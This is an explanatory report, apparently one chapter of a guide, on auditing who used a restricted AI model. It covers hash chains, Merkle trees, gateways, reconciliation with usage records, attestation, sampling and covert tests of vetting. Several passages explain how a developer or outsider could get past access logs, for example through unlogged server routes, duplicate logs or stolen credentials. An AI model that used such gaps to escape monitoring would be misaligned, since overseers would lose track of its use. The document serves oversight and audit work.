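### Keeping less, and what that costs

A developer can keep only the vetting file's entry on the identity check instead of a passport image, and add the software version and whether the software verified the signature on the passport's chip. An auditor can then confirm that the check took place before access began and was as thorough as the rule required.

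The auditor can't repeat the identity check without the images, though. Suppose the identity company discovers in June 2027 that its software had been accepting a certain forged driving licence. If the images had been kept, the company could recheck all 200 administrators in an afternoon. Otherwise, the auditor can list everyone who used that type of licence but can't tell which licences were forged. The developer could ask those people to verify themselves again, which would catch most impostors who were still there. It wouldn't help with anyone who had left, and an impostor could disappear instead of replying.

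Developers also want to recognise a refused applicant who comes back under another company's name, ideally without storing passport numbers. They can instead store the output of a hash function, which always turns the same number into the same string and can't be directly reversed. But a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and a modern graphics processor can hash all of them within seconds to find the one that matches. The developer should therefore add a secret key to the hash and have a different team or company hold that key. An auditor can then confirm that two applications used the same passport number, but not that the number was genuine.

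Replacing users' names with fixed codes has a similar trade-off. A leak from the developer exposes fewer people, but an engineer with accounts through both her employer and a consultancy will have a different code at each. The auditor will count her as two people, and if the developer bans her at one company, it may keep serving her through the other.

The record of content that takes the least storage is a label such as "scan of a listed system". Once the prompt is deleted, nobody can tell whether the software labeled it correctly. A developer that plans to rely on labels should have people check several hundred of them against the full conversations before deleting anything, and record the error rate. If the check shows that the software labels 2% of scans of unlisted systems as "listed", an auditor can estimate roughly how many breaches were mislabeled, but not which customers committed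 them.

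## Showing that the records are complete and unaltered

The developer writes its own access log, so an auditor needs a way to check the log without trusting the developer. A log has integrity if nobody has changed or removed an entry since the developer wrote it. It is complete if every use of the model produced an entry. Cryptography can prove integrity to an outsider with little overhead. It is much less useful for proving completeness, because it can only protect entries that exist, and an unlogged request has no entry.

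### Hash chains

The hash functions that disguise passport numbers can also protect a log. They convert an entry of any size into a hash of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. Changing one character of an entry changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each new hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

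> new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

If someone edits an access event, the hash for that event changes, and so does every later hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype log that works this way, with a program that recomputes the hashes and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

Someone who controls an entire hash-chained log can edit an entry and recompute every later hash. They can also delete the last 1,000 entries, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software for screening genetic designs, points out both weaknesses in its own log. The remedy is for someone else to keep a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries.

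Hash chains are also slow to check. To prove that an old entry belongs to the chain, the developer has to send data for every entry after it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that a chain of 80 million events might need an 800 MB proof for one randomly chosen event. The paper's tree-based design needed about 3 KB.

### Merkle trees

In a Merkle tree, the developer hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, is left. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

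```
                    root
              /              \
            A                  B
          /   \              /   \
        C       D          E       F
       / \     / \        / \     / \
     h1   h2 h3   h4    h5   h6 h7   h8
```

Here h1 is the hash of entry 1, C is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and so on up to the root, which is the hash of A and B.

Suppose the auditor already holds the root and wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The developer sends entry 3 and three hashes: h4, C and B. The auditor then:

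1. hashes entry 3 to get h3
2. combines h3 and h4 to get D
3. combines C and D to get A
4. combines A and B to get the root.

If the result matches the root the auditor holds, the log contains entry 3 exactly as the developer sent it. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁶ is about 67 million, the proof for any of the 50 million entries in the invented launch needs at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

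Crosby and Wallach also attach labels to the entries and carry them up the tree. If the label is a customer number, an auditor can ask for all of customer 31's requests and get proof that the developer hasn't held back any that it logged. The same method lets a developer delete old entries on an agreed schedule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would help it comply with data protection law. However, the developer has to decide which labels to use when it starts the log, because it can't change them later.

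### Lodging the root with an outsider

An inclusion proof gives little assurance if the developer supplies the root at the same time, because the developer could edit an entry and rebuild the tree. Someone outside the company therefore has to keep earlier roots. That person also needs to know that the current log still contains everything that was in the earlier log, which a consistency proof can show.

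Suppose the developer lodged a root, the hash of A and E, when the log had only six entries. The log now has eight entries, and the developer sends A, E and F. The auditor hashes A and E together and checks the result against the old root. The auditor then hashes E and F together to get B, and A and B together to get the current root. If the developer had changed entry 2 after lodging the old root, it couldn't find hashes that produced both roots.

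Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *RFC 9162* specifies both kinds of proof for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. By the RFC's formula, a consistency proof for a log of 50 million entries needs at most 27 hashes.

These methods can easily handle a staged release. Certificate Transparency protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, far more than the invented launch's average of about six requests a second.

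The developer needs to lodge each root promptly, because it can rewrite anything logged since the last root it lodged. If it lodges a root every hour, about 23,000 requests are open to rewriting at any time. With daily roots, the number is about 556,000. If the developer hands over a single root when the auditor arrives at the end of the launch, it could have rewritten all 50 million. Hourly roots are a sensible choice. The developer can lodge them without compromising confidentiality, since a root reveals nothing useful about the entries.

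A dishonest developer could also keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. Each log would pass every test on its own. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log operator can get around their checks by showing different versions of the log to different people, and they leave the solution to others. The simplest solution is for the auditor and the regulator to compare the roots they hold, or for the developer to publish every root in one place.

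### Why an intact log can be incomplete

All of these proofs cover only the entries that reached the log. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever submits an event does so correctly. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that better cryptography can't show that a log is complete. Applied to a staged release, the proof compares two possible histories. In the first, every request came from an eligible user and the developer logged them all. The second has the same requests, plus one from an ineligible person that the developer left out of the log. The log, hashes and signatures are identical in both, so a test that uses only those records must give the same result and can't safely conclude that all use was eligible.

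Zhao also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and false entries into logs kept by an AI agent's own software. A hash chain over the log flagged none of them, while a separate log outside that software flagged all 28. This is to be expected, because a hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one.

Certificate Transparency partly addresses the problem of missing records. Its logs return a signed receipt for each certificate, and browsers can refuse certificates without one, so website owners want their certificates logged. An ineligible user of a restricted model has no such reason to want a log entry.

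A developer could still send a signed receipt with every reply. An auditor could then collect a few hundred receipts from the water utility and ask the developer to prove that each request is in the log. This would catch a fault that loses ordinary entries, but it wouldn't catch missing entries for someone using the model in secret, because that person wouldn't hand over receipts.

### Numbered entries and a single gateway

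A gateway is a program that every request has to pass through before it reaches the model. It can check the user's entitlement, give the request the next number and write the log entry. If the numbers run from 1 to 50,000,000 without a gap, nobody has deleted an entry from the middle of the log.

Numbering the entries in a log doesn't show whether any are missing from the end. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a prototype that records any user data before letting it leave a protected system. The person checking the log sends it a new random value, and the log returns a signed reply containing that value and the latest entry number. The random value shows that the reply is new, and the checker can then ask for every entry up to that number.

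The prototype also writes each entry before it releases the data. When the researchers made the log fail, it released no data. A gateway for a restricted model could likewise forward a request only after the log has confirmed the entry, but a log failure would then interrupt defenders' work too.

The delay from logging should be tolerable. Shiina and colleagues measured about 43 milliseconds per entry, which added 0.44% to tasks that took two and a half minutes on average. One entry would add about 2% to a two-second request. Their log could handle nearly 880 entries a second, far more than the invented launch needs.

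A request that goes around the gateway never gets a number, so it leaves no gap in the numbering. The model servers should therefore refuse any connection that doesn't come from the gateway. An auditor can test this by trying to connect from other parts of the developer's network, including the systems engineers use for debugging.

### Reconciling the log with other records

Developers also count requests to bill customers and monitor how busy their servers are. If the log is missing entries, one of these other records may still contain them. Auditors can already compare the log with such records. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all report the amount of text processed for each request and use these records for billing.

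Suppose the access log for the invented launch contains 50,000,000 requests and the usage meter shows 50,004,000. The auditor has to explain 4,000 requests. In this example, the investigation finds:

| Requests | Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | The meter counted some retried requests twice | The same request ID appears twice on the meter |
| 1,050 | The developer's automated tests don't go into the log | The test system's own schedule |
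| 50 | Unknown; all went through one server in the hour after a software update | None yet |

The developer should start logging its tests, because a person could hide real use behind a test account. The meter probably holds an account number for each of the last 50 requests, since it is used for billing. If all 50 belong to the water utility, the update lost some ordinary entries. If they belong to an account with no entitlement, the auditor may have found ineligible use.

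An eligibility auditor can't ignore a difference of 4,000 requests, even though it is only 0.008% of the total and an accountant checking revenue might reasonably ignore it. The five outsiders imagined earlier would send only about 2,000 requests, so a tolerance of 0.01%, or 5,000 requests, would hide them.

The log and the meter can show the same total even when the log is incomplete. For example, 4,000 requests could be missing from the log while it contains 4,000 refused requests that the meter doesn't count. The auditor should therefore match individual request IDs in both directions, as Zhao recommends. Checking the meter's requests against the log finds any that are missing, and checking the log's entries against the meter finds entries for requests that may never have happened.

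The other record also has to be independent of the log. If the billing system gets its numbers by counting log entries, they will match the log however many requests are missing. An auditor should trace each count to the program that first produced it. A cloud company's invoices are useful because they come from a different company's systems. Customers' complaints are less useful, because a customer will object to paying for requests it didn't send, but someone using the model for free has no reason to report it.

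Network and computing records are less precise. One network connection can carry many requests, so an auditor would compare the volume of data. This could reveal that a whole customer is missing, but probably not that 50 requests are.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose estimating a data centre's total work, for example from power meters, and checking that the declared uses add up to it. They note that the method still has unsolved technical problems. Even if it could measure use to within 2%, it could miss up to a million requests in the invented launch, as many as 400 average users would send in 90 days, so it is better suited to finding a large secret deployment than a few ineligible people.

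### Routes that the log and the meter both miss

Baker and colleagues separate checking the uses that someone has declared from ruling out undeclared ones. Reconciliation can rule out an undeclared use only if at least one of the records covers it. The log and the meter could agree perfectly while people use the model in any of these ways:

| Route | Why both records miss it | What might reveal it |
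|---|---|---|
| An engineer queries a model server directly | The log and the meter both count requests at the gateway | Connection records kept on the model server |
| A research team runs a second copy of the model | The copy has no gateway | An inventory of every copy, and the research cluster's computing records |
| A cloud platform's data feed leaves out one customer | The developer builds both records from that feed | The cloud company's invoices to its customers |
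| A thief runs a stolen copy elsewhere | The use happens outside the developer's systems | Records of who read the model's files, and large transfers out of the network |

The first three routes depend on how the developer has arranged its systems, so an auditor should ask for a diagram of every place where the model runs before comparing any totals. Staff may also know about shortcuts that aren't on the diagram, such as an old debugging connection that colleagues use, and reporting one could save the auditor weeks of work. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

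Stolen copies are harder to rule out, because no access log can show that nobody is using a copy the developer doesn't know about. A developer can honestly make a claim that covers only use through systems that it or its cloud partners run, as long as it states this limit openly.

Reconciliation might also have found nothing wrong during the Mythos Preview incident. If the vendor system logged the group's requests, the records could have been complete even though the users were ineligible.

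### Remote attestation

A gateway helps only if it is running the right software. After an auditor reviews its code, the developer could install a different version that lets certain accounts through without recording them. Remote attestation can detect this. A processor produces signed evidence of which software is running, and someone elsewhere can check it.

The method relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the computer's operating system can't read or change. For a gateway it would work like this:

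1. The auditor reviews the gateway's code and records the hash of the approved version.
2. The developer starts the gateway in the protected area, and the processor hashes the software as it loads.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random value.
4. The processor returns the value and the hash, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one.

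If everything matches, the auditor has good evidence that the reviewed program is enforcing the entitlement list. The auditor could repeat the check every hour, or have software repeat it, instead of relying on one visit.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies the idea to a program that screens an AI agent's behaviour. An attested entitlement gateway would be similar, but its program would check who is asking.

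The entitlement list needs separate treatment because it changes whenever a customer adds or removes a user. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that model servers attest to the hash of the policy in force and record every change in a tamper-evident log. A gateway could do the same by putting the hash of the current list in each access event. The auditor could then recover the list for 14 April and confirm that it included key 204. Attestation doesn't replace the checks on vetting, though, because the gateway would enforce the list even if it were wrong.

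The auditor must also know which log the gateway writes to. Shiina and colleagues point out that a provider could send entries to one log and show people another, and both logs could pass attestation. In their design, each log creates its own signing key, and the attested program reports the key of the log it uses. An auditor would reject records signed with any other key.

Attestation of the gateway doesn't show that the gateway is the only way to reach the model. A developer could also encrypt the model's stored weights and release the key only to attested servers that accept requests from the attested gateway. Shiina and colleagues protect stored conversations in a similar way. Encrypting the weights would close the debugging route, but only if nobody at the company keeps an unencrypted copy, and researchers usually need one to improve the model.

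Finally, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of attestation evidence depends on how well the hardware's protected area works, whether the list of approved hashes is up to date and how far one trusts the manufacturer. The processor measures the software when it starts, so the hash may still match if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the gateway. A Merkle tree rests on simpler assumptions, so a developer that adopts attestation should still lodge the tree's roots.

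### What is ready to use

Developers can use hash trees, numbered entries and usage reconciliation today. For attestation, the answer depends on which part of the system it covers.

Ansari rates attestation of the model's own computation as "near-term", or roughly two to three years away. Documents from May 2026 showed that Google and Amazon sold the underlying technology, but none of the four providers compared offered attested use of a model through its API. Shiina and colleagues list a confidential AI service from Microsoft, which was not in that comparison, and work under way at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious and finds that attestation on AI chips still needs research before regulators could rely on it.

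A gateway avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't run the model. It only looks up permissions and writes log entries, which an ordinary processor can do. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which used protected areas to run safety tests on models, names its use of ordinary processors as its main limitation, but this hardly matters for a gateway. Shiina and colleagues ran their log on ordinary cloud processors with attestation. A developer could therefore attest its gateway well before it can attest the model behind it. However, Shiina and colleagues' tests don't amount to a formal security proof, and no developer appears to have put an attested entitlement gateway into service.

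The more serious doubt is whether these tools work against a party trying to evade them. Ansari finds that the available methods work when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill, but that none is adequate against a state running the model itself. Baker and colleagues expect that determined parties could get around both chip-based checks and external monitoring devices until there is much more research. For now, these tools are good at catching mistakes and careless shortcuts but offer weaker protection against a developer determined to hide a customer.

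### Zero-knowledge proofs of eligibility

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a listed bank gives each member of its security team a digitally signed credential. An analyst could prove to the developer that she holds one without revealing her name, and the developer would have less personal data to store.

The proof depends on the bank being honest and careful. If an administrator gives a credential to someone in marketing, her proof will also pass. The developer has in effect delegated the vetting to the bank, so an auditor would need to test the bank's decisions. The analyst could also lend her credential to a friend or keep it after leaving, unless the bank ties it to a device and makes it expire quickly. And if the developer never learns the analyst's name, the auditor can't check the payroll for it without the bank's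 help.

A zero-knowledge proof that a bank signed a credential takes far fewer calculations than a proof about an AI model, which involves billions. Computation is therefore less of an obstacle here than some of the literature might suggest. *Proof-of-Guardrail* describes zero-knowledge proofs as requiring prohibitively more computation than protected hardware, and Ansari expects proofs of a model's computation to need five to ten years of research, but both are discussing proofs about AI models.

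Passport chips are digitally signed, so Anthropic's users could in principle have proved their citizenship in June 2026 without sending a copy of their passports. This check would still have given the wrong result for the French engineer with a green card, because her passport proves only that she is French.

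## Testing whether the rule was enforced

Once the records are reasonably complete, an auditor can compare what happened during a launch with what the rule allowed. The auditor starts with the quicker procedures to find out where the slower ones are worth the time.

### Reading the rule and following one customer

The auditor starts with every version of the rule and a description of the controls that enforce it. The *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual*, published by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), has auditors check a control's design, then whether anyone has put it into operation, and then how effectively it operated. To judge effectiveness, the auditor asks whether the control was applied at the relevant times, how consistently, and who or what applied it.

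On a help page, OpenAI tells individuals who have problems with Daybreak to check their plan, account-security settings, hardware keys and identity-verification status. An auditor can test whether each is enforced by letting it lapse on a dummy account and seeing if the server refuses the next request.

Contracts can also show who was approved for access. OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Romanian version of its application form for organisations, includes English terms under which OpenAI approves an organisation ID, API keys and specific end-user IDs. The auditor can compare the approved IDs and keys with the log. The terms also restrict access to the customer's own personnel "with a valid need", but two auditors could easily disagree about who has one.

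Next, the auditor follows one customer from application to removal and watches staff carry out each step. For the water utility, a reviewer would open the company register, rerun the sanctions search and show how the approval became a permission on key 204. If the written procedure requires two people to approve each customer but the software lets one person give both approvals, the auditor will probably notice on the first case, but will need more cases to find out how often anyone has done it.

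### Repeating vetting decisions

The auditor then repeats a set of vetting decisions, including refusals, under the version of the rule in force when each decision was made. The auditor should preferably not see the original outcomes, since knowing that the reviewer approved a company may lead them to look for reasons to agree. They should also go back to the original source where possible, for example by searching the register again to check an ownership chart, because the chart's presence in the file shows only that the reviewer drew one.

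An auditor who only ticks off documents will repeat the reviewer's mistakes. The president of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, has made this complaint about banks and their supervisors. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) quotes him as saying that most "make sure forms are filled in correctly but don't focus on the real risks".

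The auditor should record separately whether the reviewer applied the rule correctly to the available evidence and whether the customer was actually eligible. If someone discovers a hidden owner a month after approval, the reviewer may have made no mistake, but an ineligible customer has still used the model.

With only about 200 admissions, the auditor can repeat the eligibility check for every one. If the developer admitted one ineligible organisation among 201, a random sample of 59 would have only a 29% chance of including it.

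### Tracing in both directions

To find unapproved use, the auditor works from the log back to the approvals. For each of the 50 million requests, software can look up the entitlement the credential had at the time and the admission decision behind it, then list every request that lacks either. Starting from the approvals would miss these requests, because someone who was never approved has no approval record.

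To find access that should have ended, the auditor starts from refusals, revocations, expiry dates and reported departures, and looks for any later request from the same account. It's also worth searching for refused applicants who came back under another name.

The auditor has to trace each model separately. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* relays a Bloomberg report that Cisco and the security company Dragos still had the older Mythos Preview after the US order of 12 June 2026 shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The EU's cybersecurity agency, Enisa, was invited to join Project Glasswing but then learned that it wouldn't get access. An auditor who searched the log for "Mythos" would have found requests after the cut-off that did not breach the order. A request from Enisa would have needed an explanation, and it wasn't clear at the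 time how Anthropic was deciding which members kept access.

A log with no refused requests should worry the auditor. Among 20,000 users, somebody will usually try a model they aren't allowed to use. Either the software isn't recording refusals or it isn't refusing anyone, and the auditor can find out which by sending a request from a dummy account with no entitlement.

### What a sample can show

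Some tests need human judgement, so an auditor can't run them on all 20,000 users. Deciding whether a contractor counts as an employee, for instance, may require someone to read the contract. Suppose that a share p of users are exceptions and the auditor tests n users at random. The chance of finding no exceptions is

> (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of users were exceptions, all 59 users in a random sample would be clean only 4.8% of the time. An auditor who finds 59 clean cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is under 5%. Larger samples support stronger claims, but each still leaves room for ineligible users:

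| Random cases, all clean | Claim supported at 95% confidence | Ineligible users this could still allow among 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Under 5% are exceptions | Nearly 1,000 |
| 299 | Under 1% are exceptions | Nearly 200 |
| 2,995 | Under 0.1% are exceptions | Nearly 20 |

Such limits can be acceptable in ordinary audits. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) treats an exception rate of 5% to 10% as acceptable in compliance tests. An auditor who wants 90% confidence and can tolerate a 5% rate must test 48 cases and find no exceptions (HUD, 2011).

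Finding an exception weakens the claim that the rule was enforced. A table from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, reproduced in McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, gives an upper limit of 4.9% on the exception rate when a sample of 60 cases has no exceptions. One exception raises the limit to 7.7%. In a sample of 300, one exception raises it from 1.0% to 1.6%.

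If exactly one of the 20,000 users is ineligible, an auditor who tests 299 of them has about a 1.5% chance of including that person. Raising the chance to 95% would mean testing 19,000 users. The auditor has a better chance of finding at least one of the 38 former employees whose accounts are still live, but will still miss them all more often than not:

> 1 − (1 − 38 ÷ 20,000)²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.43, or about 43%.

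These figures assume that the auditor recognises every exception in the sample. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, notes that evaluating a sample addresses only the likelihood that it contains a proportionate share of deviations, not how the auditor treats them. If an auditor would recognise only half of the ineligible users, 299 clean cases support a claim of "under 2%" rather than "under 1%".

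The sample also has to come from the whole launch. To save time, an auditor might visit ten customers and test 30 users at each. Suppose one customer's administrator switched on access for the wrong department, so all 100 of its users are ineligible. A random sample of 299 users from the whole launch would include at least one of them about 78% of the time. The ten visits would include that customer only 5% of the time.

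An auditor may instead choose risky cases, such as companies just below the ownership threshold. This is a good way to find exceptions, but the formula no longer applies, and an auditor who finds none can't infer the exception rate among the other cases.

Sampling can test whether a control usually works, but it can't support the claim that *only* eligible people used the model, because any sample of practical size will probably miss ineligible users if there are only a handful.

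### Matching every user

Comparing names and dates needs little judgement, so software can check every account. The auditor gets a dated staff list from each of the 200 customers and matches each account in the log against that customer's list. In principle, this finds every former employee whose account stayed open and every request sent from an account after its holder left.

The list has to include the dates when people joined, changed jobs and left. A list from the last day of the 90-day stage would show the about 38 accounts still open to former employees, but it would miss most of the nearly 1,000 people who left earlier and whose accounts the developer has since closed.

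An inspector general auditing the US Federal Emergency Management Agency found that 75% of the departed staff accounts examined had stayed active after the person's last workday, HSToday reported. The agency had introduced a process in 2019 for scheduling account removals for that day, so the problem was how the process worked in practice.

An inspector general examined a list of 18,454 active contractor employees at the IRS, the US tax agency. About 10% of them should have been listed as having left, according to The Washington Times (2024), and 13 still had access to the network. In nearly 300 cases, the investigators couldn't determine what access a former contractor might have because the IRS couldn't find the person's identification number. A developer can avoid this problem by recording the employee number that the customer assigns to each account holder. Without those numbers, a 2%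 failure rate in matching names across 20,000 accounts would leave 400 to resolve by hand.

A payroll match also misses people who are still employed but should have lost access. MeriTalk reported that GAO found delays at the IRS in cutting off access for employees on administrative leave. The auditor therefore needs the dates of leave and role changes as well as departures.

Customers can do some of this matching themselves, and more often than an auditor can. GAO closed a recommendation to the Federal Housing Finance Agency after the agency began checking bi-weekly that it had removed access for people who had left.

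Full matching can support the claim that only eligible people used the model if each customer is itself eligible, its staff list is honest and complete, each account has one user, and the log contains every use. If an engineer lends a friend his laptop, the friend's use will pass the check. So will use by a fictitious employee whom an administrator has added to both lists. The auditor should therefore get the staff list from payroll instead of from the team that manages access, since that team could hide its own mistakes.

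### Covert tests in other fields

All the procedures so far rely on records. In a covert test, someone tries to get in and sees what happens.

One of the largest covert tests concerned shell companies, which do no real business and can hide who owns money. International rules require the firms that set up these companies to establish who the owner is. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013) tested this rule with clearance from a university ethics board, and reported the project, known as "Global Shell Games", in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*.

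The researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and emailed company-formation firms around the world. They asked what forming a company would cost and which identity documents the customer would need to provide. They assigned the customer profiles at random, so that some firms heard from an apparently low-risk customer and others from a riskier one. To avoid detection, they waited at least three months before approaching the same firm again.

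Findley and colleagues count 7,146 approaches to 3,773 firms in the first round, in 2010–11, and about 5,400 approaches in a second round in 2020–21. The published percentages don't add up to exactly 100%:

| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the customer | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for an authenticated identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for an identity document without authentication | 10.2% | 9.1% |
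| Asked for no identity document | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the first round, 22% of the replies required no identification. A customer who wanted an untraceable company would have had to approach about 11 firms on average. US firms rarely answered, but 274 of the 660 that did were willing to go ahead without any identification.

Firms refused risky customers about as often as low-risk ones, so their checks, where they had any, didn't depend on risk. The results were no better in the second round, even though governments had tightened their rules between the two. Findley and colleagues call the comparison tentative because the pool of firms had changed. They also point out that new public registers of owners don't require proof; the British register, for example, has an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

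The experiment measured whether firms asked for a document. It didn't measure whether they would have noticed a forged one.

GAO's tests of radioactive-materials licences involved far fewer applications but went further. The materials are used in medicine and mining, but could also be used in a "dirty bomb". A company needs a licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or from a state that issues licences in its place. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) describes the first test, in which investigators applied in the name of a business that existed only on paper. The NRC approved the application within four weeks, according to Government Executive's *Undercover officials get license to buy dirty bomb materials* (2007). The investigators then altered the licence to make it appear to allow an unlimited quantity.

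The NRC reacted quickly. According to GAO, the NRC suspended its licensing programme on 1 June 2007 and on 12 June issued stricter guidance that generally required a site visit or a face-to-face meeting before the agency granted a new licence.

GAO later tested the site visits. For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators created three companies and rented an empty space for each. They left the spaces empty so that the companies would fail the visit, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. In two cases, the officials asked searching questions and the company got no licence. In the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and the company got a licence. In a blog post giving the regulator's account, Duncan White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, wrote that the investigators altered this licence too and placed orders with two suppliers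 that could have brought them double the authorised quantity.

One success in three attempts gives a poor estimate of how often the visits fail, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But the NRC learned from the test which step had gone wrong. It gave officials more training and in 2019 updated its guidance to require in-person visits to all unknown applicants.

For the third test, GAO forged licences instead of applying for one. From 2020 its investigators set up five shell companies and altered images of real licences they had found online, according to New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *GAO finds vulnerabilities in security of Radioactive Materials* (2022). GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two sellers accepted the forgeries and shipped the material, which GAO refused on delivery. In 2016, GAO had recommended that sellers confirm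 each licence with the regulator. NRC staff proposed a rule to require this, but the commissioners split 2–2 in March 2024, and the recommendation was still open in March 2026.

### Testing an AI developer's vetting

Nobody appears to have published a covert test of an AI developer's vetting. The closest public evidence is complaints from applicants. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says that OpenAI refused them after they passed Persona's identity check, although Anthropic's programme had admitted them without difficulty. OpenAI may have made a mistake or correctly applied a different rule. Either way, the post can't show how often ineligible applicants get in.

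A developer could commission a test, but the testers would need written permission from a senior person outside the vetting team. OpenAI's terms treat false information on an application as a material breach of contract, and a tester could also violate anti-fraud law. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that in traditional security testing the attacker often works for the target or on its behalf. That arrangement is right here too, provided the reviewers handling the applications don't know about the test.

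The random assignment in Global Shell Games would work well for testing eligibility checks. Testers could submit two sets of similar applications that differ in one fact, such as whether a company from an excluded country owns the applicant. If the developer approves both sets equally often, its ownership check probably isn't working. Some test applicants also need to be eligible, because otherwise a developer that refused everybody would pass the test.

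A large sample is less useful for testing a restricted launch. Findley and colleagues could email thousands of firms that made their own decisions, but in a restricted launch a single developer decides who gets access. The developer might process 100 similar applications with the same software, and testers would then learn little more from all 100 than from one.

Covert tests are much better at finding a weakness than at showing that there isn't one. The vetting in the invented launch had to catch about 99.5% of ineligible applicants. Even if every attempt were independent, testers would need 598 refusals in 598 applications to support that catch rate with 95% confidence, and the launch has only 210 real applicants. Ten refusals in ten attempts would support only the claim that the developer admits fewer than 26% of such applicants.

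Testers also can't legally use a forged passport to test an AI developer's identity checks, even with the developer's permission. They would probably have to apply under their own names on behalf of a real company that is ineligible. This would test the ownership search and the final decision, but the developer would have to test forgery detection separately, using specimen documents. The testers would also need to start early, since some programmes require a business registration that is at least a year old.

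If an ineligible tester gains access to the model, the developer can close the account immediately, which makes the test easier to end safely than GAO's purchases were. But sending even one request would break the eligibility rule. To avoid this, the rule can exempt named testers, or testers can stop as soon as the model becomes available in their account.

GAO's forged licences show how enforcement can fail after vetting, because the sellers relied on a copy of the licence supplied by the customer. A forged approval letter won't work if the developer's servers look up the customer's entitlement. It could still fool a cloud company or security partner that grants access after seeing a letter or an email, so those companies should confirm each approval with the developer. A covert test can check whether they do.

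### Decoy credentials and outside reports

A decoy credential is a key or login that no legitimate user has reason to use. The developer plants it where a thief might look, such as a code repository or a contractor's system, with the agreement of whoever runs that system. The credential doesn't give access to the model, but any attempt to use it triggers an alert.

Decoy keys are good at catching people who collect keys in bulk. If a thief steals 20 keys and one is a decoy, the chance of an alert is 5% if the thief tries one key at random and 100% if the thief tries them all. A decoy won't catch an engineer's friend who uses the engineer's login, so months without an alert are weak evidence that nobody got in.

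Sometimes outsiders supply the evidence, as Bloomberg's source did in the Mythos Preview incident. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group that gained access used a contractor's credentials along with information from a leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. An auditor can use details like these to decide which accounts and dates to examine.

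Auditors can also look at criminal markets. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes sellers on Telegram who offer stolen session tokens with money-back guarantees and bulk discounts. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*, the research behind that article, recommends continuous monitoring for reused tokens. The advice is sound, though Okta sells a product that does this.

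These sellers mostly deal in ordinary accounts. If one advertised Daybreak Red access, the auditor would need to check the claim, because unofficial resellers sometimes supply a different model than they advertise. The auditor can ask whoever reports the access for the exact time of a request and the model's reply. If the log contains that request, the auditor can identify the account behind it. If the reply is genuine but the log has no matching entry, the auditor has found a gap in the log as well.

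Customers are another source of evidence, since OpenAI's terms require them to notify the company immediately of suspected unauthorised access. An auditor should read and count these notices. If 200 customers with 20,000 users report nothing in 90 days, some customers may not be checking for unauthorised access.

### Grading exceptions

An audit of a launch this size will probably find exceptions, some far more serious than others. The auditor can grade each one by how long the access lasted, what the model would do for the person and how many people had access. Anthropic and the White House were working on a similar standard for safeguard failures in June 2026, according to a Politico report relayed by IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The proposed standard would score how far a bypass went, which capabilities it opened and whether it had real operational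 effects.

The duration of improper access runs from the moment a person should not have had access until the access stopped working. If the records don't show when it began, the auditor should assume the longest period consistent with them. To assess capability, the auditor can use the developer's own tests, such as OpenAI's comparison of Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The auditor should count everyone who could have used the access, such as all 500 members of a chat channel connected to an agent.

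Here is how an auditor might grade four invented exceptions:

| Exception | Duration | Capability | People | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A former engineer's Blue account stays open | 4 days | Little more than the public gets | 1 | Low |
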